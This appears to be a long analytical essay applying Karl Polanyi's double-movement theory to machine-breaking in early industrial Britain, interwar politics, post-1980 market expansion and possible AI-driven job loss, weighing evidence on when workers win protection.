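The bargaining worked for short periods. Hosiers agreed to restore the old prices in March 1811 and made further concessions that November. But the agreements were voluntary, and a hosier who ignored them could undercut the rest. The knitters therefore turned to Parliament and collected over 10,000 signatures for a bill to regulate the trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, thought their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", the followers of Adam Smith. The Commons passed a much weaker version of the bill, and the Lords rejected it. Lord Sidmouth, the Home Secretary, said he hoped nobody would bring such a principle before them again.

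The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by shearing its surface with heavy hand shears, had more to fear from the machine itself. The shearing frame threatened to end their trade. They had relied on old laws regulating the woollen industry until Parliament repealed them in 1809. By early April 1812, most small workshop owners around Huddersfield had taken down their frames or seen Luddites smash them. The owners of the large mills held out, and at Rawfolds, William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers drove off the attackers and fatally wounded two. Luddites later shot dead another mill-owner, William Horsfall.

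In Lancashire and Cheshire, workers attacked power looms, and machine-breaking mixed with food riots and radical politics. A crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, and a firm at Middleton announced that it would stop using its own.

The government responded with force. In early 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. About 13,000 regular troops moved into the three regions, and Randall cites an estimate of 35,000 men including local militia. Christopher Klein of History.com says about two dozen Luddites were hanged.

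Machine-breaking had a small, local effect on adoption. The smaller Yorkshire workshops did not put their shearing frames back while the disturbances lasted, but the big mills never stopped using theirs. Randall concludes that the Lancashire weavers won no concessions on power looms. The number of power looms rose about sixfold between 1813 and 1820. In April 1826 rioters in Lancashire broke another 1,000 in three days, but this did not stop the increase.

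### The Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, was the main winter work on arable farms. Labourers beat the grain by hand with a flail and could earn up to half of their winter income this way. A horse-driven threshing machine multiplied output per worker by about five, and women and boys could help run it. It created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

In August 1830 a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers in east Kent warned their neighbours to stop using the machines, then broke the machines of farmers who refused. A court gave the first offenders only four days in gaol, which encouraged others. As the riots spread, people also demanded higher wages and better poor relief, and farmers joined in, asking for lower tithes, the payments they owed to the Church. Threatening letters were signed "Swing".

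Some magistrates and farmers raised wages or put their machines away. The government sent troops and set up special courts. Griffin quotes totals of 644 prison sentences, 19 executions and 505 people transported to Australia.

Yet the labourers did delay the return of threshing machines. Farmers who tried to repair or replace theirs risked arson for years afterwards, and in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until the early 1840s. Griffin regards this as arguably the greatest success of the Swing riots.

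### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have also blamed the riots on bad harvests, enclosure, stingy poor relief and news of revolution in France. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm with one was for sale or rent. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

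Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without. The average parish had 0.31 riots, and each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots after adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riot.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to isolate differences in adoption that were unrelated to the labourers' mood, much as Aidt and Franck had used distance from Sevenoaks. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and fewer riots. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, clay made no clear difference to unrest. It was also unrelated to spending on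 poor relief or to the share of people who worked on farms.

On this basis they estimate that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That is about seventeen times the simple estimate, and it can't be read as the effect of a single machine because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a machine advertised in the newspapers. If the newspapers mentioned about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine stands for eight others, and the effect of one actual machine would be nearer 0.7 riots. Wheat parishes may also have differed in other ways that mattered in a bad year like 1830, although the earlier calm counts against this.

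Threshing machines almost certainly made riots more likely, but they don't explain the timing of the riots. Farmers in West Sussex had used the machines for nearly forty years before anyone attacked them in 1830. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire, saying that one has to ask why the forest was dry, because someone will always throw a match.

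Whether machines led to riots seems to have depended partly on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work on the smaller groups of parishes, but the results fit Polanyi's argument about enclosure and the pace of change.

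### Would wages have risen anyway?

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting he had been wrong. A manufacturer who installs a machine may earn more profit while paying less in wages, which can shrink the total available to support workers. Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, quotes Ricardo's conclusion that the workers' hostility to machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

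Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the poor laws while the weavers were protesting, but nobody has found the moment when he was persuaded.

They restate his point in modern terms. Employers hire based on what one more worker would add, not on average output per worker. A machine that takes over a task can greatly raise that average while leaving less for an extra worker to do. Wages may still rise if a related trade expands, as weaving did after the spinning machines, or if new technology creates new kinds of work. The power loom did little of either. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this changed with the railways and heavy industry, which needed people to design, repair and keep records, and that such jobs became widespread only after about 1850.

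They take from E. P. Thompson the argument that workers also need power. Weavers who worked at home had chosen their own hours, and many kept weaving for starvation pay partly because they hated factory discipline, though there were also few other jobs. Mill owners agreed not to hire each other's runaway workers, while the law barred workers from combining to raise wages. On this account, workers gained widely from machinery only once they had the vote and effective unions.

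More optimistic economic historians reply that machinery eventually raised living standards, and that war, poor harvests and very fast population growth held wages back at first. They think wages would have been even lower without the machines. The two sides also measure real wages differently. Gregory Clark's figures show average real wages rising by 40 percent between 1770 and 1833, while Charles Feinstein's show 21 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a price index that leaves wages roughly flat until the 1820s or later. Almost everyone agrees that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, and nobody disputes that the handloom weavers were ruined.

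The date of that upturn is a problem for the argument about power, because wages began to rise some thirty years before the Reform Act of 1867 and the union laws of the 1870s. Growth and new industries could evidently raise wages without much political help. Power may better explain who shared in the gains and how soon, since cotton factory workers saw little increase until about 1850. Even if the optimists are right about the average, a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been about sixty when the general rise began. Joel Mokyr, one of the optimists, accepts that the wait was longer than a typical working life.

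### Delay without a law

The Swing rioters did better than the Luddites by Polanyi's test of slowing a change to a bearable pace, probably because of who owned the machines. Many farmers had little to lose by giving up a threshing machine, since labour was cheap in winter and they had to help support idle men through the poor rate. Small farmers who could not afford a machine also had reason to want them gone, and in 1822 a Norfolk farmer bribed labourers to break one. Barns were also scattered and easy to burn. A cotton manufacturer with a large mill, by contrast, could put soldiers at the windows, and he risked losing his market to competitors if he went back to handlooms.

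The labourers' gains still depended on fear, and many did not last. Employers who had raised wages during the riots soon cut them. By 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement.

A law could have bound every employer, including those who refused to negotiate, without anyone having to threaten them. The weavers and knitters understood this, so they put great effort into petitioning Parliament. But they had no votes, and few members had any reason to take up their cause the way Tory reformers later took up the ten-hour day. In 1812 Parliament instead passed a law to protect the machines.

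## Does market expansion always bring protection?

In 1944 Polanyi thought the self-regulating market was finished. Governments of every kind had abandoned it in the 1930s, and he expected democratic societies to take control of their economies after the war. But in the 1970s and 1980s, many governments began extending markets again. Even Fred Block and Margaret Somers, who defend much of his work, conclude that he was a "failed prophet", according to *Karl Polanyi as a critical realist?* (2016).

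Polanyi may have misjudged only the timing. Or protection may have followed markets in nineteenth-century Europe for reasons that don't hold everywhere.

### Needs and power

Polanyi often writes as if a society that needs protection will get it. The sociologist Beverly Silver objects in *Forces of Labor* (2003) that he largely leaves out power. In his account, the self-regulating market does so much harm that governments must eventually replace it, even if the people it harms are too weak to force them to. Popular movements influence only what replaces it.

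In *The iron law of democratic socialism*, Gareth Dale (2014) traces this confidence to the socialists Polanyi read in Budapest and Vienna. Polanyi attacked Marxists for treating history as the product of fixed laws. But the socialists he preferred, including Eduard Bernstein in Germany, also believed in such a law. They thought democracy would inevitably spread from politics into the economy.

Polanyi's own book contains good evidence that needing protection is not enough to win it. He says Western nations protected themselves with tariffs and social laws, while colonised peoples had no such protection and suffered terribly. They needed it at least as badly as Lancashire weavers did, but they had no government of their own to demand it from.

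The best reply drops the idea that society acts to protect itself. In *Polanyi's Double Movement and the Reconstruction of Critical Theory*, Block attributes protection to people's actions and argues that people sometimes have the opportunity, power and capacity to change the structures around them. Polanyi's daughter, Kari Polanyi-Levitt, also denied that her father meant the double movement as an automatic repair mechanism. This makes the theory more believable but weaker, because people may or may not achieve protection.

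Silver's work helps to explain when workers can win protection. She distinguishes three kinds of power. Workers have associational power when they form unions and parties, marketplace power when employers can't easily replace them, and workplace power when a stoppage in one spot would halt production elsewhere. One kind can grow while another shrinks. The assembly line reduced workers' marketplace power by letting employers hire people with no industrial experience, but it also let a few strikers stop a whole plant. The handloom weavers, scattered in their own homes, had little power of any kind.

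Silver also separates protests by workers who are losing an established position from protests by new groups who are gaining strength as their industry grows. She names the first kind after Polanyi and the second after Marx. The Yorkshire croppers are an example of the first kind, and the American car workers of the 1930s are an example of the second. The distinction shows a weakness in Polanyi's theory, because the people with the most reason to resist a change may be losing their bargaining power as they fight it.

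### "Society as a whole"

Polanyi presents the main conflict of the nineteenth century as one between the market and "society as a whole". *Class* (2023), a chapter in a collection edited by Dale, Christopher Holmes and Maria Markantonatou, objects that people at the time saw mainly a conflict between classes. The chapter argues that Polanyi describes the horrors of industry vividly but neglects the exploitation, monopoly and political repression that sustained them, and that he assumes everyone benefits when one class protects itself.

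British history supports much of this objection. The mill-owners who fought the ten-hour day were part of society too, and the grain tariffs that protected landowners made workers pay more for bread.

Polanyi does say that particular classes carry out protection, and class conflict is central to his chapters on the 1920s. But he says little about how one class overcomes another's resistance. This leaves open the possibility that governments and owners gave way when they needed or feared workers, regardless of how much damage markets had done.

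Silver offers evidence that war helped workers win protection. From the late nineteenth century, rival states increasingly needed workers as soldiers and weapons makers. Workers used this leverage in militant struggles, and governments extended workers' rights to secure their loyalty. British union membership rose from about four million in 1913 to about eight million in 1920. If war produced much of the protection that Polanyi attributes to market dislocation, markets could expand in peacetime without provoking a comparable response.

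### What would count against the theory?

In *Marxism after Polanyi*, the sociologist Michael Burawoy (2013) points out that Polanyi's countermovement includes fascism and Stalinism as well as the New Deal and social democracy. If all of these count, along with tariffs, central banks and gasworks inspections, only a government that left the market entirely alone could disprove the theory. Polanyi thought that was impossible, so almost no evidence could count against him.

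The theory also sets no time limit for a countermovement to appear. By Polanyi's own dating, British workers waited about forty years for enough protection, so a defender of the theory could argue for decades that a missing countermovement is still coming.

*Polanyi's Double Movement and Capitalism Today* compares how people use the idea of the double movement. Polanyi used it to explain one historical sequence that ended in the collapse of the 1930s and 1940s. Some of his followers see a permanent contradiction that only the end of capitalism can resolve. Others see an oscillation in which market expansion provokes a swing back towards protection. Only the oscillation view yields a forecast, and it cannot be tested until someone defines what counts as a swing and how long it may take.

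Polanyi's readers also disagree about how much protection is enough. Dale, in *Social democracy, embeddedness, and decommodification*, describes a "soft" Polanyi, who wanted to keep markets but regulate them, and a "hard" one, who wanted socialism. On the soft reading, the welfare states built after 1945 were the countermovement's great success. Hannes Lacher, a Marxist scholar of international relations, takes the hard view that these welfare states betrayed everything Polanyi hoped for, because most people still had to sell their labour to live. Polanyi's widow, Ilona Duczynska, wrote that he "thought jolly little even of the welfare state proper".

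Dale finds support for both readings and thinks neither fits the whole of Polanyi's life. In the 1930s Polanyi called for an end to private ownership of the means of production. Later he told his friend Oscar Jászi that the market should operate freely except in land, money and labour.

The soft standard is more useful for judging whether workers win protection, if applied strictly. A law or contract counts as enacted protection if it is binding and limits, slows or compensates for the loss of work. Unemployment insurance meets this test, but the weavers' petition for a minimum wage does not, because a petition is not binding regardless of how many people sign it. When a regime abolishes unions in the name of protecting the nation, this counts as protection for workers only if they got something in return that they could enforce.

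### The deadlock between the wars

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. Polanyi argued that this promise turned disputes over wages and benefits into a threat to democracy. Suppose a depression threw people out of work. If banks lent more to revive business, prices rose, exports fell and the currency came under pressure. If the government borrowed to pay for relief or public works, the deficit could also put pressure on the currency. The remaining way to defend the currency was to cut wages and benefits, and unions and labour parties existed to prevent such cuts.

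In Britain, this conflict brought down a Labour government in 1931. Labour was unwilling to cut benefits, which the unions opposed, or to leave the gold standard, which almost everyone regarded as unthinkable. The government that replaced it cut benefits, introduced a means test and left the gold standard.

Polanyi says that labour parties also had to leave office "to save the currency" in Austria, Belgium, France and Germany. He gets at least one date wrong, since the German Social Democrats left the government in March 1930, not 1931. But they left in a dispute over paying for unemployment insurance, which fits his argument well.

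Polanyi thought the deeper problem was that workers and employers held different kinds of power, so each could obstruct the other but neither could run the country. Dale, in *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation*, quotes Polanyi's unpublished notes, in which one class holds economic power and the other has political power "in virtue of numbers". Workers' parties could intervene in business through parliament. Employers controlled the factories on which everyone depended, and they turned people against elected governments. Even a hint that socialists might seize property could start a financial panic.

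Fascists offered a way out, which was to keep the market economy and destroy the parties and unions that interfered with it. Polanyi thought they needed powerful allies more than a mass following. Hitler had a huge movement, Mussolini had a small one, and the Spanish dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera had none. In each case, people already in high office let them take power. In July 1932, the elected Social Democratic government of Prussia gave way to the mere threat of force.

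The United States left the gold standard in 1933, at the start of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Until then, bankers could resist almost any reform by warning that it would endanger the currency. Polanyi believed that ending this power saved the country from "a social catastrophe of the Continental type". The government then created public jobs, old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, and protected workers' right to organise.

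The argument about gold persuasively explains what governments could not do, but it explains less about what they chose. Germany introduced exchange controls in the summer of 1931, which gave it some room to change course, yet Chancellor Heinrich Brüning went on cutting wages and spending. Polanyi also contradicts himself about fascism. He says that the condition of the market system alone determined its role, but also that fascists could take power in Germany and Italy only by exploiting unsolved national issues. Mussolini came to office in 1922, well before the slump. Polanyi gets around this by arguing that Italian fascism became a distinct social system only about ten years later.

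Workers' allies probably mattered as much as currency policy. In Sweden, which had left the gold standard in 1931, the Social Democrats made a deal with the farmers' party in 1933 that provided price supports for farmers and public works for the unemployed. In much of central and eastern Europe, by contrast, Polanyi says peasants had turned against urban workers soon after the First World War.

### Markets without a countermovement after 1980

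After the Second World War, governments, employers and unions in many rich countries reached settlements that partly protected workers. Silver explains why these settlements arose and broke down. When employers treat labour purely as a commodity, workers resist and the system loses legitimacy. Concessions restore order but eventually reduce profits. Employers and governments then break the settlement to restore profits, and workers resist again.

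Silver adds that the settlements were affordable partly because they covered so few of the world's workers. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein argued that capitalism could share its gains with several hundred million Western workers and stay profitable, but not with several billion people in poorer countries.

This fills a gap that Eppo Maertens, in *Polanyi's Double Movement*, identifies. Polanyi explains how free-market ideas took hold in nineteenth-century England, but not why they keep coming back. Burawoy gives a similar answer to Silver's, which is that free-market policy is a recurring strategy for overcoming capitalism's own problems. He therefore replaces Polanyi's single great transformation with three waves of market expansion:

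- The first, in the nineteenth century, turned mainly on labour, and workers responded by demanding labour rights.
- The second began after the First World War and turned on money. Governments responded by regulating their national economies and extending social rights.
- The third began with the oil crisis of 1973. It brought labour and money back under the market and added nature, through the sale of water, air and land.

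Burawoy's scheme allows for the return of markets, which Polanyi did not foresee, but it does not imply that another countermovement will follow. Burawoy speaks of "real or imagined" countermovements. According to Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, he thought an effective response to the third wave would have to be global, and he was pessimistic about it.

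Some protections expanded after 1980. Britain introduced a national minimum wage in 1999 and Germany in 2015, and most rich countries spent a larger share of national income on social programmes in 2019 than in 1980, mainly on pensions and health care. But workers lost bargaining power. In the United States, the share of employees who belonged to a union fell from about 20 percent in 1983 to about 10 percent in 2023.

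The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *A triple movement?*, asks why no broad alliance formed against the market even after the financial crisis of 2008. She argues that weak leadership can't fully explain this, because political elites in many countries behaved alike. Finance had replaced industry as the main source of profit, so strikes did less damage. People without secure jobs also came to see union members as a privileged minority. Governments had lost much of their control over money and investment, but that doesn't explain why opponents of austerity failed to organise across borders as investors had.

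Fraser's own explanation adds a third force, which she calls emancipation. Feminists, anti-racists and others attacked post-war protection because it often supported domination. Many welfare systems, for example, were designed around a male breadwinner whose wage supported a dependent wife. These movements could ally with defenders of protection to make it fairer, or with supporters of markets to escape it. Fraser thinks the dominant groups within them gradually moved towards the supporters of markets, which made free-market policy look liberating and left its opponents defending an order that many people had good reason to dislike.

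Fraser's argument corrects Polanyi, who says little about who suffers under protection, but it is less convincing as the main explanation for what happened after 1980. Fraser does not measure how much the alliance mattered, and some of these movements' biggest victories, such as laws against discrimination at work, restricted employers. The decline of unions seems to explain more. In Denmark and Sweden, which also have open economies and strong women's movements, about two-thirds of employees still belong to unions, partly because unions there help run unemployment insurance.

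The countermovement may also have arrived late, in a form Fraser did not want. Luban (2017), in *The Elusive Karl Polanyi*, notes that the word "protection" was prominent in Donald Trump's inaugural address that year. Tariffs and limits on immigration are old forms of protection. Researchers have since asked whether industrial robots, too, pushed voters towards the radical right. But a tariff may save one worker's job while raising another's cost of living, so its effect on workers as a group is uncertain.

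### When does protection come?

The vote helps workers win protection, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Textile workers got the Ten Hours Act without it, through Tory and Radical allies. New York's elected legislators limited bakers to ten hours a day, but the United States Supreme Court struck down the law in 1905. Polanyi thought the Constitution protected property so strongly that American voters were "powerless against owners".

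Worker organisation comes closer to being a requirement for protection. The ten-hour campaign depended on it, and Congress protected union organising in 1935, after a year of large strikes. Yet Germany in 1932 had one of the strongest labour movements in the world, and the Nazis destroyed it within months of taking power. With about six million people unemployed, German workers could achieve little by striking, and many farmers and shopkeepers were voting for Hitler.

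These cases suggest that protection is most likely when organised workers have allies in other classes and the state is free to legislate and spend. Where workers can vote but have weak organisations and few allies, governments can let protection lapse without much risk. The authoritarian outcome seems most likely when workers are strong enough to frighten owners but can't assemble a majority able to govern. The cases are few, and anyone choosing them already knows how they ended. The conditions also affect one another, since a government with broad support can give itself more room to act, as Roosevelt did by leaving the gold standard.

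Alliances affect both whether workers win protection and which workers get it. Silver observes that workers facing intense competition often try to shut other workers out, and that employers and states exclude some workers too. Roosevelt depended on Southern Democrats in Congress, and the Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers in the South.

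## Does AI-driven job loss fit Polanyi's theory?

In 1834 Parliament pushed people into the labour market by taking away the relief that had let them live partly outside it. When a company replaces its clerks with software, it pushes them out of that market, but they still have to sell their labour to live, and fewer employers will buy it.

Polanyi thought it absurd to expect a community to put up with joblessness and "the shifting of industries and occupations" merely because the economic effects might be negligible in the long run, but he mainly had slumps and foreign trade in mind. Burawoy (2015), in *Facing an unequal world*, argues that Polanyi overlooked "excommodification", in which something people used to buy and sell drops out of the market. Burawoy adds that the market can look attractive to those outside it. Someone who can't find a job may want one more than they want protection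 from the market.

### Exposing incomes to the market

AI might still count as a market expansion if it leaves more people's incomes exposed to the market. Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues this in *The Next Great Transformation*, an essay in The Ideas Letter. He thinks AI is deepening a disembedding that began earlier, as manufacturing declined and unions weakened. His main example is professional work, where law firms, accountants and consultancies are giving software the document review and basic research that junior staff used to do. Even if total employment holds steady, this removes the junior jobs where careers start, and education and effort no longer lead as reliably to a better job.

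Office workers already sell their labour, so AI creates no new labour market for them. But many employers have partly sheltered them from the market by training them, promoting them and paying them a steady salary. If AI leads employers to withdraw that shelter, workers' incomes will depend more on the current market price of their work. This would expand the market in Polanyi's sense, though much more mildly than the New Poor Law did.

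Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* reads Polanyi more strictly. It argues that his market system required a gold standard and a government that left the labour and land markets entirely alone, so it can't have returned while labour law and the welfare state survive. This reading fits Polanyi's definition, but it would also exclude most of the nineteenth century, since Parliament was passing factory laws before it passed the New Poor Law. Treating exposure to the market as a matter of degree is more useful.

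### Knowledge and judgement for sale

Other writers fit AI into the theory by adding to Polanyi's list of fictitious commodities. In *Knowledge as a fictitious commodity*, published before generative AI came into wide use, Palumbo (2020) proposed knowledge as the fourth. He reads Polanyi's history as a series of attempts to commodify land, then labour, then money. Each attempt provoked protection, but flaws in that protection helped supporters of the market regroup and try again. He thinks the knowledge economy is the latest round of commodification.

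Palumbo describes two ways governments and companies commodify knowledge. The first is turning shared knowledge into private property through patents and copyright. Academic publishers, for example, commonly require researchers to sign over the rights to their articles, then charge universities to read them. The second is "digital Taylorism", named after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory jobs into small timed steps. Managers use software to do the same to professional work, and auditors check whether each person follows the procedure. Once the work is routine, temporary staff can replace anyone who objects. Palumbo argues that governments tried this out on public employees, and that the main target is now the middle classes, whom the welfare state had protected well.

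Palumbo follows Polanyi closely in treating markets as something states build, but adds that the cycle repeats and that the middle class is its latest target. It is less clear whether knowledge counts as a fictitious commodity. *"Knowledge" as a Fictitious Commodity*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, uses Polanyi's own test of whether people produce it for sale, and answers "both yes and no". Companies do create knowledge to sell. But more spending doesn't reliably yield more knowledge, people pursue it for many other reasons, and work done for sale often isn't the most useful. People also usually create knowledge together, and it isn't naturally scarce.

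Cosmonaut's *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation* (2026) makes a similar claim about data. In *Getting Polanyi Right*, Burlamaqui (2025) argues that Polanyi confused the moral claim that some things should not be left to unregulated markets with the claim that they cannot become commodities. In his view, laws and institutions make things commodities, so almost anything can become one.

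Polanyi's other reason for calling labour a fictitious commodity matters more for job loss. Nobody can store labour or separate it from the person who does it, but neither limit applies to the output of a generative AI system. The developer trains the system on text that people mostly wrote for other purposes, then sells what it produces. That output is a genuine commodity by Polanyi's definition because it is made for sale, and it can sit unsold on a disk without anyone going hungry. The harm falls on people who sell the same service as labour, which Polanyi already counted as a fictitious commodity. Adding a fourth fictitious commodity therefore explains little about job loss, though it may explain a good deal about universities and publishing.

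AI also complicates Palumbo's view of property rights. In his account, copyright takes knowledge away from the people who share it. But writers who sue AI developers over training data are using copyright to protect their living, and many want developers to pay them, which would create a new market. Burawoy noticed that other movements also led to new markets, as when environmental campaigns sometimes ended with a market in permits to pollute.

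### A new machine or a change in the rules?

AI could instead be a technical change that matters to the theory only where someone removes the rules protecting workers. Palumbo comes close to this view, giving technology an "ancillary" role and putting state policy first. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly argues that bargaining power and market concentration affect the outcome more than the technology does.

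Polanyi did not blame machinery alone and would have agreed with much of this. But workers can lose protection without anyone repealing a law. Farm labourers rebelled in 1830 even though there had been no law against threshing machines to repeal. Existing rules can also cover fewer people as work changes. Unemployment insurance generally helps people who have lost a job, but not graduates who can't find one. A union contract may protect a company's own clerks but not those at a supplier that automates.

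AI fits Polanyi's theory when it makes more people depend on selling their labour without protection, whether because a government removed the protection or because the work moved to where the protection doesn't apply. If displaced workers keep a secure income and a realistic way back into work, AI is a large technical change but hardly an expansion of the market.

### American, European and Chinese ways of embedding AI

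Shapiro thinks the countries that absorb AI without a political breakdown will end up stronger than those that merely build it first. He credits the welfare state with much of the West's success in the Cold War, because it let Western societies go through industrial change without turning to extremists. He compares three current approaches and thinks none of them is adequate.

The United States promotes innovation and does little to cushion its effects. Shapiro points to $52.7 billion for semiconductors under the CHIPS and Science Act, about $369 billion for clean energy and industry under the Inflation Reduction Act, and an executive order of December 2025 against state regulation of AI. He calls the order a ban, but Illinois still enacted a law on large AI developers in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. He expects the American countermovement to become increasingly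 illiberal unless protection improves.

The European Union adopts AI more slowly and protects people better. It spent €3.3 trillion, or 19.2 percent of GDP, on social protection in 2023, and its AI Act places duties on employers that use AI. Shapiro worries that Europe owns too little of the technology to share in the profits, which could leave it with stability but little influence.

China manages the pace of automation. According to Shapiro, the authorities have held back driverless taxis partly because millions of people drive for a living, but have sped up automation in factories, logistics and elder care, where an ageing population leaves too few workers. He considers this a real form of embedding, but a brittle one because it depends on surveillance and official orders instead of consent.

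The American figures cover several years of subsidies to industry, while the European figure covers a single year of social spending, so they aren't directly comparable. The United States also spends heavily on pensions and health care. Shapiro cites no official statement explaining why Chinese authorities delayed driverless taxis, and companies already run them in several Chinese cities. A deliberate delay would slow the change, as Polanyi wanted, but it would count as enacted protection only if a binding rule required it.

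Shapiro agrees with Polanyi that markets survive only if governments protect people from them, and that governments should sometimes slow a change down. His main addition is that protection should cover income as well as jobs. If more of a country's output comes from computers and less from employees, wage bargaining and payroll-funded benefits will reach a shrinking share of it. His proposals include income support that rises automatically when an industry sheds workers, insurance for people who have to take a lower wage, and public funds that invest in AI. He also wants governments to support socially valued work such as care and teaching, because cash alone would not replace the status that a job gives.

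He warns that companies can move their profits abroad to avoid paying for all this. Voters then turn to tariffs and migration controls, which governments can still enforce. Shapiro treats mobile capital as a difference from Polanyi's time, but today differs in this way only from the decades after 1945, since governments on the gold standard also feared losing money abroad.

### What leverage do replaceable workers have?

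The largest difference from the nineteenth century is that AI may let employers keep producing without workers, which factory owners mostly could not do. Suppose an insurer earns £10,000 a day from claims that its clerks process, pays the clerks £7,000 and has no other costs. Each day of a strike costs it £3,000 in lost profit, so it has a reason to settle. If software could process the claims for £6,000 a day, the insurer would make £4,000 without the clerks, and a strike would give it an occasion to switch. Even an insurer that would rather keep its clerks could use the price of the software to hold down their pay.

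Machines also made the handloom weavers replaceable, but the mills needed large numbers of other workers, who later built strong unions. AI would break with that history only if it could also do most of the new jobs it helped to create. In *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition*, a newsletter essay responding to Shapiro, Weston accepts that people and machines may complement each other for longer than some forecasts assume, but he still thinks the chance that labour becomes less scarce is serious enough to prepare for. This risk gives workers a good reason to bargain while employers still need them.

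Burawoy points out that a growing pool of people without work also weakens those who have it. Some workers who could no longer put pressure on employers have organised elsewhere. In Argentina, unemployed workers known as *piqueteros* blocked roads and sought an alliance with workers who had taken over failed factories.

Workers whom software can replace still have the vote, which the Chartists lacked. It is probably their best source of power, because it counts for as much after they lose their jobs as before. But earlier cases suggest that votes achieve little without organisation and allies, and a government that fears losing investment may hesitate even when most voters want protection.

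Purchasing power gives workers less leverage than it seems to. Companies need customers, so mass unemployment would hurt many of them. But an employer that keeps its clerks pays all of their wages, while the clerks spend most of the money at other companies. Each employer therefore has a reason to automate, even if employers as a group would do better by holding back. This gives governments a good reason to support incomes, but workers who have lost their incomes can't bargain by threatening to spend less.

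Some jobs that software can't do will also remain. If software handles every step of a claim except one, the few clerks who do that step can stop the whole process by walking out. But they may use this power only for themselves, and their employer has a strong incentive to automate that step next, as happened with the croppers' work.

### Four steps from harm to protection

Shapiro thinks some kind of countermovement is almost certain. Burawoy hoped for one after the 2008 financial crisis, was disappointed, and concluded that it might never come. Four things can show how far a response to AI has progressed: material harm, a grievance that people attribute to AI, organised demand, and enacted protection.

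Material harm means that people lose jobs, pay, hours or prospects because of AI. High exposure to AI is not evidence of harm, because a tool that can do part of a job may help the worker who does that job. Evidence would count against this step if it showed that pay and employment in exposed occupations kept up with those in similar but less exposed ones, or had fallen behind before employers began using AI. Loss of standing, which Polanyi cared about most, should count as harm where it is measurable, for example by how many graduates take jobs that don't need a degree.

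People harmed by AI must also connect the harm with AI. A farm labourer could see the threshing machine, but a graduate who hears nothing after applying for a job can't tell whether the cause was software, high interest rates or a better candidate. If people who lost work mostly blamed immigration or trade, that would be evidence against a grievance about AI, even if their anger decided elections. If worry about AI were just as common among people whose work it hadn't affected, the worry would probably come more from the news than from experience.

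Burawoy notes that, according to research on social movements, grievances alone never explain collective action. People also need money, contacts, a political opening and a persuasive way to present their case. Organised demand therefore means that a union, party or campaign asks for something specific and works to get it. Polls showing widespread anxiety would not be enough. If unions and parties rarely raised the subject, or dropped it when other issues came up, that would count against this step.

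The enacted protection step requires a law or contract that deals with the loss of work. A law against dangerous AI capabilities may be valuable, but it does not address job loss. Failed bills, voluntary promises and unenforced laws would count against this step.

The steps need not come in this order. People may organise against job losses they only expect. Fear would then be provoking the response, and Polanyi's emphasis on actual dislocation would need revising. A government may also protect workers who have not organised to demand protection, as the Berkshire magistrates did in 1795. Given the forty-year wait after 1834, a lack of laws by the end of 2026 would be weak evidence that none will come. Years of continuing harm while the campaigns against it shrank would be much stronger evidence against a countermovement.

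## Whose jobs and wages have automation and AI reduced?

Computers and industrial robots mostly took work from people on low and middle wages, such as clerks, machine operators and assembly workers. AI's clearest effect so far is on people in their early twenties who would once have started out in office jobs. Employers have mostly hired fewer of them rather than dismissing them, and economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

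### The task model

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard version in 2018, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) builds on it to study Latin America. Automation first displaces workers, because an employer needs fewer hours of labour once a machine does the task. But it also lowers costs, so the employer can cut prices and sell more, and then needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. For example, cash machines let American banks run each branch with fewer tellers, but the economist James Bessen found that banks responded by opening more branches, and the number of tellers held up for about thirty years.

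New technology can also create new tasks. David Autor and colleagues traced new job titles through eight decades of American records and found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But the workers who lost their jobs may not get the new ones, which may come too late for them, as they did for the handloom weavers.

Whether the average wage rises depends on two numbers:

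average wage = output per worker × labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of total income that goes to workers rather than owners. Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and labour's share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. Automation then raises output per worker by 10 percent, to $110,000, but labour's share falls to 54 percent. The average wage falls 1 percent, to $59,400, while the owners' income per worker rises from $40,000 to $50,600. The average wage would rise only if labour's share stayed above about 54.5 percent.

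The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why labour's share fell. It also describes an average, which can rise while many people's pay falls.

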